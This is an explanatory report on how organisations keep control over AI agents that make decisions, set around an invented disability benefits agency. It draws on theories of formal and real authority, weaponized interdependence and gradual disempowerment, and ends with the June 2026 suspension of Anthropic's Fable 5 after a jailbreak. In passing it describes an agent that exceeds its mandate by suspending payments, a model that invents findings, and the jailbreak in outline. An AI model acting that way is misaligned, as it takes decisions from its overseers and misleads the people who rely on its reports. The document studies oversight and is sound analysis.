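# Control over AI models and autonomous agents that make organisational decisions

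## What it means to control an AI system that makes decisions

Companies, public bodies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prepare decisions, and some now let the systems make and carry out decisions. Each system is built around an AI model, a computer program that has learned from data to sort, predict or write. Few organisations train a leading model of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models, and it calls the other countries, to varying degrees, dependent states. An organisation in a dependent state may therefore share control over its own decisions with a foreign company and that company's government.

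Many examples come from benefits offices. At the Kansas labour department, machines now handle "auto-adjudication" and staff concentrate on the cases that need human judgement (PYMNTS, *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work*, 2026). Other American states face financial penalties if they make too many payment errors, and are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan food-aid applications for mistakes before any money goes out (Marketplace, *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors*, 2026).

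### One claim and the parties behind it

In an invented example, a disability benefits agency in a dependent state uses an AI agent to sort claims. A claimant sends a form and two letters from a doctor. The AI agent reads them, looks up earlier payments in the agency's database and puts the claim into one of three queues: pay, ask for more documents, or review for a suspected error. An official sees this proposal with a short reason, and approves or changes it. The agent's model comes from a foreign company and runs on the machines of a cloud host, a business that rents out computing power.

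An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a sequence of actions towards a goal, with limited step-by-step direction. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds "little to no human oversight" to the definition. This addition makes the definition too narrow for the benefits agency, where the amount of oversight is in question.

The foreign company is the provider, which develops an AI model or serves it to others. The agency is the deployer, which uses the agent in its own work and is responsible for the result. Under European Union law, as defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a body is also a provider if it has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the agency were in the Union and had commissioned the agent itself, it could be legally responsible as the provider of a system whose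 central part another company can change.

| Party | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's home government | The conditions on which the provider may serve foreigners | Foreign access to the model |
| Provider | The model, its refusals, its price and its terms of use | The agency's access |
| Cloud host | The machines and the price of computing | The service on which the model runs |
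| Agency | The agent's instructions, its permissions and the rules for review | The agent |
| Agent | The queue and the proposed outcome for each claim | A quick payment, by sending the claim to review |
| Approving official | The outcome of the claim on the desk | One proposal at a time |
| Claimant | The information in the claim | Nothing directly, though an appeal may reverse the outcome |

In practice, the chain can include more organisations. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims* reports that Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs has developed a tool that extracts medical details from veterans' claims. The department was among the first to try a secure environment that the Department of Finance had set up on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

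There is disagreement about who should have the last word in such a chain. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two answers. The first gives the provider a privileged position because it knows the model's capabilities and dangers best and sees them earliest. Wang objects that the provider does not know the local rules, the contracts or the damage that a particular action could do, and does not bear the full consequences, a situation he calls "authority without consequence". He instead proposes a layered arrangement, in which providers keep strong authority over the release of dangerous capabilities and the deployer decides whether a particular action goes ahead. That seems right for the benefits agency as far as it goes, but the right to decide is of little use if the agency has no practical way to exercise it.

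### Five abilities

The agency's control over the agent consists of the abilities to direct it, inspect its work, correct it, stop it and replace it. The agency can lose one of these abilities while keeping the others.

Directing the agent means setting its goal, its instructions and its permissions, which define what it may do with the tools and resources it can reach. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a guide for organisations by the law firm Bristows, warns that an agent may have broad access under tight instructions, or narrow access with wide discretion. The agency therefore has to limit both access and discretion, and enforce in the software the limits it has written in the contract. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* says these limits need spelling out because an agent, unlike a human employee, does not bring judgement and caution to the job by default.

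Inspection means finding out what the agent did with a claim and on what basis. The agency can log the documents the agent read, the model version and the official's response, but it cannot see inside the provider's service. Wei and Shu (2026) call this "audit asymmetry" in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. A user who knows the model only through the provider's documents and interface may be unable to reconstruct why it refused or altered an output. One inspection before launch is also not enough. In MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, the AI chief of the US Social Security Administration describes agents as "nondeterministic" and wants agencies to keep sampling their output after they go into service.

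An official can correct a single decision by reversing the outcome of that claim. If the agent keeps misreading letters from a certain clinic, somebody has to fix the cause, over which the agency has less control. It can rewrite the agent's instructions or add a rule, but it cannot retrain the provider's model.

To stop the agent, the agency can cut off its access to the database. Bristows still advises deployers to write into the contract both the right to suspend an agent quickly and the supplier's duty to help, because the right may be hard to exercise without contractual backing.

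Replacing the agent means continuing to pay claimants without it, using another model or people. Wei and Shu, who write about armed forces, treat replaceability as the central design principle. A system meets it if the user can swap one model for another, or fall back on a reduced mode of working, without losing its policies, its records or human authority. Their test, which suits a benefits agency equally well, is whether the work can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

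An organisation may have the right to stop an AI agent but be unable to do its work without it, so its ability to do that work needs separate attention. In a hypothetical agency, 96 examiners each handled 25 claims a day, or 2,400 in all, before the agent was introduced. Now eight officials approve the agent's proposals on the same number of claims, and the other examiners have left. The agency writes the agent's instructions, reads its logs, reverses bad outcomes and can switch it off within a minute. If it does so, the eight officials can examine only 200 claims a day by hand, and the backlog grows by 2,200 every working day. After two weeks, 22,000 people are waiting.

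Keeping the examiners would protect the agency against that, but not against every way it could lose the model. The agency may have spent two years fitting its instructions, tests and forms to one provider's model. A rival model may respond differently to the same instructions, so switching would require new tests while claims keep arriving.

An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, eases part of the problem. The agency can keep a copy, run it on its own machines and modify it, whatever the developer later decides. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services worked on the operator's own premises with modest computing power and money. These results make replacement plausible for some services, but they do not establish that a model small enough to run this way could triage disability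 claims as well as the foreign one.

People can also serve as the reserve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists human-in-the-loop designs among the ways to maintain critical functions when AI systems fail, but notes that there is little concrete evidence of how well such measures work for AI. The eight officials in the example would be a poor reserve even though they are in the loop.

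### Advice, approval and action

How much an AI system decides depends on what happens to its output. It gives advice if it summarises a doctor's letters and leaves an official to reach a conclusion. It makes a recommendation if it proposes an outcome that takes effect only after a person approves it. It makes a decision if payments start or stop on its output alone, without anyone's approval. An agent under development in Riverside County, California, is near the advisory end of this range. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the 'human relationship'* (2025) describes how it searches databases and benefit portals on its own to help fill in application forms.

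One system can fall under several of these headings for different decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select benefit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promises that its staff will always make the decisions on the selected cases. The model therefore gives advice on payments, but it may have much more influence over who is reviewed. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, so roughly four in five people reviewed go through the process without any error being found. If officials accept the model's selection without question, the model has in effect decided who bears that burden.

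A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. The benefits agency could combine the two. An official would approve every refusal and every payment above a set sum, while smaller payments would go out automatically under a supervisor who watches the totals and can pause the agent. Bristows mentions transaction value and the system's confidence score as possible triggers for approval.

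Both terms can apply whether or not the person exercises any judgement. In the example, each official receives 300 proposals a day. Over seven working hours, that leaves 84 seconds per proposal, including time to read the doctor's letters. Bristows doubts that sign-off within seconds in a high-volume workflow means much, and thinks that approving each action may become unworkable at greater scale.

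*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets a stricter standard. A person oversees a system effectively if and only if they can change what happens (causal power), know enough about the system and the situation (epistemic access), can control their own actions (self-control), and intend to do the job properly (fitting intentions). An official with a working "reject" button has causal power but may lack epistemic access if the screen shows only the agent's summary. Working conditions also matter because they can erode motivation and attention, as *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes.

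By this standard, public promises of human review are not very informative. Australia's Department of Social Services, which lists Microsoft Copilot among its tools, has promised that a human will check all AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. That promise does not establish how much the reviewer knows or how long the check takes.

### Two ways of losing control

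Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. An organisation can also lose control of its own decisions when someone else takes the system away. The causes are either outside or inside the organisation.

The supplier of an AI system, or the supplier's government, can withdraw or alter it from outside the organisation that uses it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) lists changes in price, terms of service, permitted uses and continued access as risks for users of an outside provider. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that existing continuity plans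 had not covered such an event, because the provider had not failed. The law required the withdrawal, and the provider could not restore access itself.

Changes to a model are harder to notice. Suppose the provider updates its model overnight, and the agent starts referring more claims with handwritten letters for review. The agency has changed nothing, and its staff will notice only if they compare this week's queues with last week's. Wei and Shu call this version drift, and stress that even a beneficial update can change the pattern of errors. They add that once an institution has built its work around one family of models, the mere possibility of withdrawal gives the provider influence in bargaining.

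An organisation can lose control of an agent from within in two ways. The agent may exceed its mandate, for instance by suspending a payment when its task was to flag the claim. Or it may stay within its mandate while people stop judging its proposals independently and simply approve them, which is known as rubber-stamping. Officials who rubber-stamp proposals keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but real authority, the effective control over what is decided, passes to the agent.

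Some definitions of loss of control exclude the second case. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The benefits agent does not fit that description, because the agency could switch it off today. *Signals in the Noise* also describes a slower loss of control through drift, dependency and the displacement of human participation, and it locates this loss in the whole system around the model.

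Even on the wider view, delegating a decision does not necessarily mean losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish the permanent disempowerment of humanity, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The same reasoning applies to a single office. An agency that lets an AI agent pay small claims unsupervised still controls the task if it samples the results and keeps enough examiners to take over.

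Internal and external loss of control can worsen each other. Officials who only approve proposals get out of practice at examining claims, and an agency that sees them idle may not replace those who leave. If the foreign model then becomes unavailable, the agency no longer has the people who could have done the work. The external loss can also weaken internal control. Wei and Shu point out that a person can remain nominally in the loop while an outside supplier in effect determines the options.

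### What each kind of evidence can contribute

A minister who wants to know whether an agency still controls its AI agent can use theory to decide what to check, such as whether the official who approves a claim knows as much about it as the agent that processed it. Theory is not enough to estimate how often things go wrong. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, and Wang considers his method better for judging which arrangement suits an institution than for forecasting.

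Cases of withdrawn access show that a supplier or a government can cut users off, and which users had a substitute ready. But these cases are too few, and their politics too different, to estimate how often access is withdrawn. Surveys cover more organisations, so they can estimate how many rely on foreign models and how many require a person's approval. However, they record only what respondents know and are willing to report. A manager who says that officials check every claim may never have calculated the 84 seconds per claim.

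Establishing cause and effect requires experiments. Researchers can give an agent a business to run or an office role and observe where it oversteps. They can also run a seeded-flaw test, in which they plant known faults in real work and count how many the reviewers miss. The agency could run one itself by mixing faulty proposals into the day's 2,400. Outside experiments differ somewhat from the agency's working conditions, often using short tasks, small stakes for the participants and models that providers have since replaced.

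Operating records cover real work over long periods, but the companies that publish them choose what to include and may have a product to sell. Incident reports establish that a particular failure happened, and a good one traces it step by step. Most omit the total number of decisions the system made, so readers can't calculate how often it fails. If officials at the agency have stopped reading the 300 proposals they approve each day, but the agent happens to be right about nearly all of them, no incident report will record the lapse in review.

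## Theories of why delegation weakens control

An official may have the right to reject every proposal and still decide very little. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained this with a mathematical model of a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its managers or a thesis adviser and a student. The model also partly fits an official who approves an AI agent's proposals.

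### An approver who lacks the facts

The superior and the subordinate can carry out at most one of several projects, which look alike until someone investigates them. Each of them can put effort into investigating. An investigation reveals either what every project is worth or nothing, and it succeeds with probability E for the superior and e for the subordinate. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth aB to her on average. The number a (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his favourite suits her.

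If the superior's investigation succeeds, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate knows what the projects are worth, she approves his proposal, because his favourite benefits her on average, while a project picked blindly could do serious harm. If neither knows, they pursue no project and gain nothing.

The subordinate therefore gets his way unchecked with probability (1 − E)e, which is his real authority in the model. The superior's expected benefit, before she deducts the cost of her effort, is EB + (1 − E)eaB.

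In the invented benefits agency, the official is the superior, the AI agent is the subordinate, and the possible outcomes of a claim are the projects. Suppose B is 1 and the agent's investigation succeeds nine times in ten, so e is 0.9.

| Official's chance of knowing the facts | Agent's real authority | Official's benefit if a = 0.9 | Official's benefit if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.9 | 9% | 0.981 | 0.927 |
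| E = 0.1 | 81% | 0.829 | 0.343 |

When an official's E falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the official keeps the same right to refuse, but the agent's real authority rises from 9 to 81 per cent. A badly suited agent then does nine times as much damage. If a falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the official loses 0.486 when E is 0.1, compared with 0.054 when E is 0.9. The agency's eight officials are close to the bottom row, because each can examine at most 25 of the day's 300 proposals by hand, which puts E at about 0.08.

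Even a conscientious official may check little, and so have a low E. In the model, the gain from extra checking is proportional to 1 − ae. With e at 0.9, that is 0.73 for an agent with an a of 0.3 but only 0.19 for one with an a of 0.9, so a superior has little reason to check a good subordinate. Workload and urgency lower E further. Aghion and Tirole find that close supervision becomes harder as the number of subordinates grows, and that a superior under time pressure investigates only briefly, or approves without checking if a is high enough.

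### The case for giving a subordinate more authority

The same model contains an argument for delegation. A human subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate, because his findings will often make no difference. If she gives him the formal right to decide, he investigates more. She loses control over the choice, but he makes it with better information.

A superior may give up little by delegating. Her right to overrule a subordinate matters only when both know the facts and they disagree, so it is worth Ee(1 − a)B, where B is her benefit from the decision she prefers. If she knows the facts with probability E = 0.1, he knows them with probability e = 0.9, and they agree with probability a = 0.9, the right is worth 0.009B. If delegation raised e from 0.90 to 0.92 and left E unchanged, her expected benefit would rise from 0.829B to 0.836B, even though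 she could no longer overrule him. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate decisions that matter relatively little to them and to keep those they know well from experience.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior reviews the result, reversing it only if the loss from leaving it in place exceeds the cost of reversal. This closely resembles human-on-the-loop oversight.

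In the model, organisations benefit when superiors are somewhat overloaded, because a superior with too many subordinates cannot interfere much with any of them. This assures subordinates that their initiative will pay off.

That argument is much weaker for an AI agent. The agent at the benefits agency does not investigate less carefully because an official overruled it last week, unless someone trains it on the rejections or stores them in its memory. Overloading the officials therefore does not make the agent take more initiative, though it may save salaries and time. The agent may well find out more if it has wider permissions, such as access to the payments database, but the agency can grant these and still require an official's approval.

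Other assumptions also fit an AI agent poorly. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing says so, because a blind choice could hurt him too. An AI agent may instead make something up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that attackers who used an AI model in a 2025 espionage campaign had to check its findings by hand because it had invented some of them.

The model's superior also knows a, whereas the agency can only estimate it by sampling claims. If an update by the provider lowers a from 0.9 to 0.3 and nobody notices, the officials will continue to check as little as before, although an extra check is now worth almost four times as much. The model also omits the possibility that skills fade with disuse or that a foreign provider withdraws the subordinate.

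Aghion and Tirole claim that supervision discourages effort, but they exclude misconduct that everyone can recognise in advance, such as embezzlement, where more checking improves behaviour. A referee pointed out that delegation could even make a subordinate less diligent if he already knew of a project that suited him and harmed his superior. They reply that the contract should rule out such a project or give the superior a veto over it, as tight permissions do for an AI agent.

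Real authority is also hard to measure. Counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate can be misleading because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates may not propose what they expect the superior to reject. At the benefits agency, a low rejection rate could mean that the agent's proposals are good or that the officials have stopped reading them.

### Power over a hub

The provider and its government require a different theory. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that economic networks give some states lasting power over others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

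A bank that needs to exchange payment messages with other banks will choose the service that most of them already use, so a few intermediaries, or hubs, come to handle most of the traffic. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries such messages, served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks built SWIFT for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for political ends. The state can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

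To collect information through a network hub or cut other countries off from it, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel its operator to act. Farrell and Newman compare US power over two networks. In financial messaging, the United States could do both if its allies agreed. On the internet, it could collect huge amounts of information from companies on its territory, but it had no suitable institutions for making online firms cut other countries off.

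Woodward and Rogoyski apply the chokepoint effect to the most capable AI models, where the hub is a small group of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The American government's June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed that export-control law now gives it a power over these models that it lacked over online firms in 2019.

The panopticon effect could also apply to AI services. Whenever the benefits agency's AI agent reads a doctor's letter, the text passes through the cloud host's machines. If the host or the provider is subject to another country's law, that country's government may be able to demand whatever records the company keeps. Farrell and Newman describe a precedent in PRISM, an American surveillance programme under which the government could compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners. How much a government could learn from an AI service would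 depend on what the companies store and who holds the encryption keys.

The benefits agency can leave a model supplier more easily than a bank can leave a payment network, which weakens the comparison between them. A bank gains little from abandoning SWIFT unless the banks it deals with move too, but the agency can change models on its own once it has paid for new tests. Farrell and Newman exclude markets such as oil from their argument, because buyers have many sources and no single point controls supply. The market for models that can sort benefit claims may come to resemble the oil market, because an agency can download an open-weight model. Suppliers have much more control over tasks that only a few leading models can do.

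The main objection to the theory is that interdependence also constrains the supplier. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose views Farrell and Newman discuss, expect global networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided over time. Nye adds that interdependent states hesitate to attack each other because they would also harm themselves. AI developers need foreign customers, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider these companies commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings.

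Farrell and Newman answer that the important networks have become more centralised, contrary to what Keohane and Nye expected. But they accept that coercion gives its targets a reason to leave the network. The American decision to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers seems to have led China's government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski add the example of satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny others GPS, even its European allies paid for their own system, Galileo.

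The supplier's side suffers these losses slowly. If the benefits agency loses its model, its backlog starts to grow that day, while the supplier's country loses influence only as its customers find or build substitutes. The provider loses sales sooner, but it does not decide whether its government imposes an export ban. Mutual dependence therefore protects the agency better against the provider's commercial decisions than against decisions by the provider's government.

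### More rules and less control

Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that regulating organisations that use AI can backfire. As rules multiply and AI systems become more complex, an organisation may acquire more committees, policies and reports while losing practical control over its systems.

Frimpong describes four mechanisms that weaken control. Authority becomes fragmented when legal, compliance, security and technical units each get a share of it. Governance becomes symbolic when an ethics committee can advise but cannot block anything. Control moves to suppliers when the organisation relies on them for its models, and even for the tools it uses to demonstrate compliance. Paralysis sets in when so many people must review a problem that nobody acts in time.

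Six propositions turn this into something researchers could test. The measures in the table adapt Frimpong's indicators to the benefits agency.

| Proposition | Claim | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| P1: fragmentation | Regulatory pressure adds oversight structures and disperses the power to decide | Number of units that must agree before anyone changes the agent |
| P2: symbolic governance | Regulatory pressure adds visible structures without a matching gain in control | Share of oversight bodies with a veto |
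| P3: outside control | Reliance on outside AI separates responsibility from control | Share of faults that only the provider can correct |
| P4: paralysis | Layers of procedure slow down intervention | Hours between an alarm and a suspension |
| P5: inversion | Organisations with much formal governance and dispersed authority are more prone to inversion | Formal structures compared with success in overriding the agent |
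| P6: conditions | Complex AI, dependence on suppliers and weak internal authority strengthen the effect | Differences between agencies on these three points |

Frimpong presents all six as exploratory and reports no tests of them, but calls for empirical work in several sectors and suggests an index of the gap between formal governance and actual control. Frimpong also cites an earlier study, written with a colleague, as evidence that many AI governance roles are advisory and short of resources. That is consistent with P2 but does not show that regulation is the cause.

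Some of the propositions would be hard to test as they stand. P3 could be true without any regulation, since buying a model from outside reduces control by itself. P5 is nearly circular because its indicators include an inability to override the AI system, which is part of the definition of inversion. Comparing heavily and lightly regulated organisations would also mislead if regulators concentrate on the systems that were already hardest to control. A better test would follow similar agencies before and after a new rule and measure how quickly each can suspend its agent.

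Aghion and Tirole's model also gives a reason to doubt that adding overseers necessarily reduces control. Suppose each reviewer can easily reach a 10 per cent chance of learning the facts about a claim but cannot exceed it. If five reviewers investigate independently and share what they find, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one learns the facts. If reviewers can vary their effort more freely, each may leave the work to the others, and the combined chance can fall. Reviewers with conflicting interests may have more reason to investigate for themselves. The effect of adding a committee therefore depends on what its members can find out and whether they can act on it.

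Frimpong recommends that regulators examine whether an organisation has the technical access and authority to intervene, and that they require suppliers to accept audits and suspensions.

### When stopping becomes too costly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if many institutions delegate to AI at the same time, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI. These parts of society serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. People also have some influence because they are needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems do the work, that influence shrinks, and a loss in one area can speed up losses in another. For instance, companies that profit from automation may use their wealth to influence the rules on it.

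A public body's employees are a safeguard as well as a source of labour. Examiners at a benefits agency can object to an unlawful instruction, warn the press or refuse to carry it out. If the agency replaces most of them with an AI agent, a minister who wants to deny valid claims needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use Amdahl's law to explain why the remaining human steps in a process become harder to keep. This rule from computing states that the part of a process that has not been speeded up limits the speed of the whole. If a claim takes 60 minutes of human work and an AI agent completes its steps almost instantly, handing over the first three minutes makes the process about 5 per cent faster. When only six minutes of human work remain, handing over three of them doubles the speed. Removing one of the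 last human checks therefore appears to save more time, relative to the whole process, than removing an earlier one.

Pistillo and colleagues write about AI developers, which compete fiercely on speed. A benefits agency has no competitors, so the pressure on it is probably weaker, though a growing backlog or a budget cut could have a similar effect.

Dependence on an agent also raises the error rate at which stopping it is worthwhile. The head of the benefits agency can legally switch the agent off however many examiners she has, but with current staff this would delay 2,200 of the day's 2,400 claims. Suppose she considers one wrongful refusal as bad as delaying ten claims by a day, and that the officials make no errors. On a single day's figures, stopping the agent is then worthwhile only if it wrongly refuses more than about 9 per cent of claims. The threshold would be 5 per cent if the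 agency had kept enough examiners to process half the claims by hand. With the full staff, stopping the agent would delay no claims, so any wrongful refusal would justify it.

A partial stop can be much less disruptive. Suppose the agent proposes to refuse 8 per cent of claims, or 192 a day. The eight officials can examine 200 a day by hand, so they could take over every proposed refusal while payments continue automatically. This works only if the fault affects only refusals and someone has set up the agent so that its functions can be switched off separately.

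Sienicki and Sienicki object that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically reverse it. If the benefits agency's former examiners are willing to return, the agency can recover within weeks, though with a large backlog. Recovery takes much longer if they have found other work and nobody is left to train their successors. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most worrying where many agencies reach that point at the same time, because none could then borrow experienced staff from another.

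## Cases in which access to a model was withdrawn or made conditional

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide, less than five hours after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. The shutdown exposed users of AI models to the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman had described for payment networks.

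Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair security flaws in software.

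### The June directive

The directive followed the discovery by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, of a way to phrase requests that got Fable 5 to do what its safeguards should have prevented (a jailbreak). Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June and then described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

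On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had cut everyone off.

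| Date in 2026 | Decision | Access to Fable 5 | Access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for all foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Department exempts listed organisations, for Mythos 5 only | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Department ends the requirement for both models | Users worldwide, from 1 July | A set of US organisations |

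Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted the organisations on an attached list and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5.

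Four days later Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad. Their access now depended on the company's release policy and its understanding with the government. That kind of restriction may be harder to challenge than a licence requirement, because there is no order to contest in court.

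### A licence requirement in a private letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The bureau administers export controls on goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

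The procedure is quick because few people have to agree. At a congressional hearing in July, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

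Lawyers considered the use of these powers on a running service new. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights, or trained parameters. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since. Mayer Brown also points to a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

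American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The question is whether answering a prompt counts as such a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely argument, which concerns distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. A foreign developer could use it to copy some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing the model's weights. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model a controlled release.

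The requirement was also unusually broad. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign person, including citizens of allied states.

Some lawyers are less sceptical. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer, but Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention their answers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence.

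On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not decide whether the department had exceeded its powers.

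According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, but it sued the US government rather than Anthropic. A contract with a provider does not bind the provider's government, and it can hardly require the provider to break export law. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that customers usually had no contractual remedy. They cite Mayer Brown's note, which does not discuss customer contracts, and a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Their conclusion is plausible, but evidence from actual contracts would strengthen it. Some customers may have had a right to a refund or to help with moving to another model, though neither would have restored access to Fable 5.

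### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Officials feared that the jailbreak let users use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. They had also begun to distrust Anthropic over an earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan, relying partly on *The Washington Post*, write that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved the list. Anthropic later added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

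Anthropic cut that company off at the government's request. This withdrawal was separate from the June letter, came weeks before it, and affected one foreign customer. Outsiders learned of it through the press. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first refused to act on Amazon's report. A source close to Anthropic disputes both points.

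Anthropic objected that the June directive was disproportionate and not supported by enough evidence. The letter gave no specific details of the danger, and officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied generally, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

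Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's much less capable Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the tests cover only the technique that Amazon reported. Officials could reasonably have seen that technique as a warning that users would find worse ones. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

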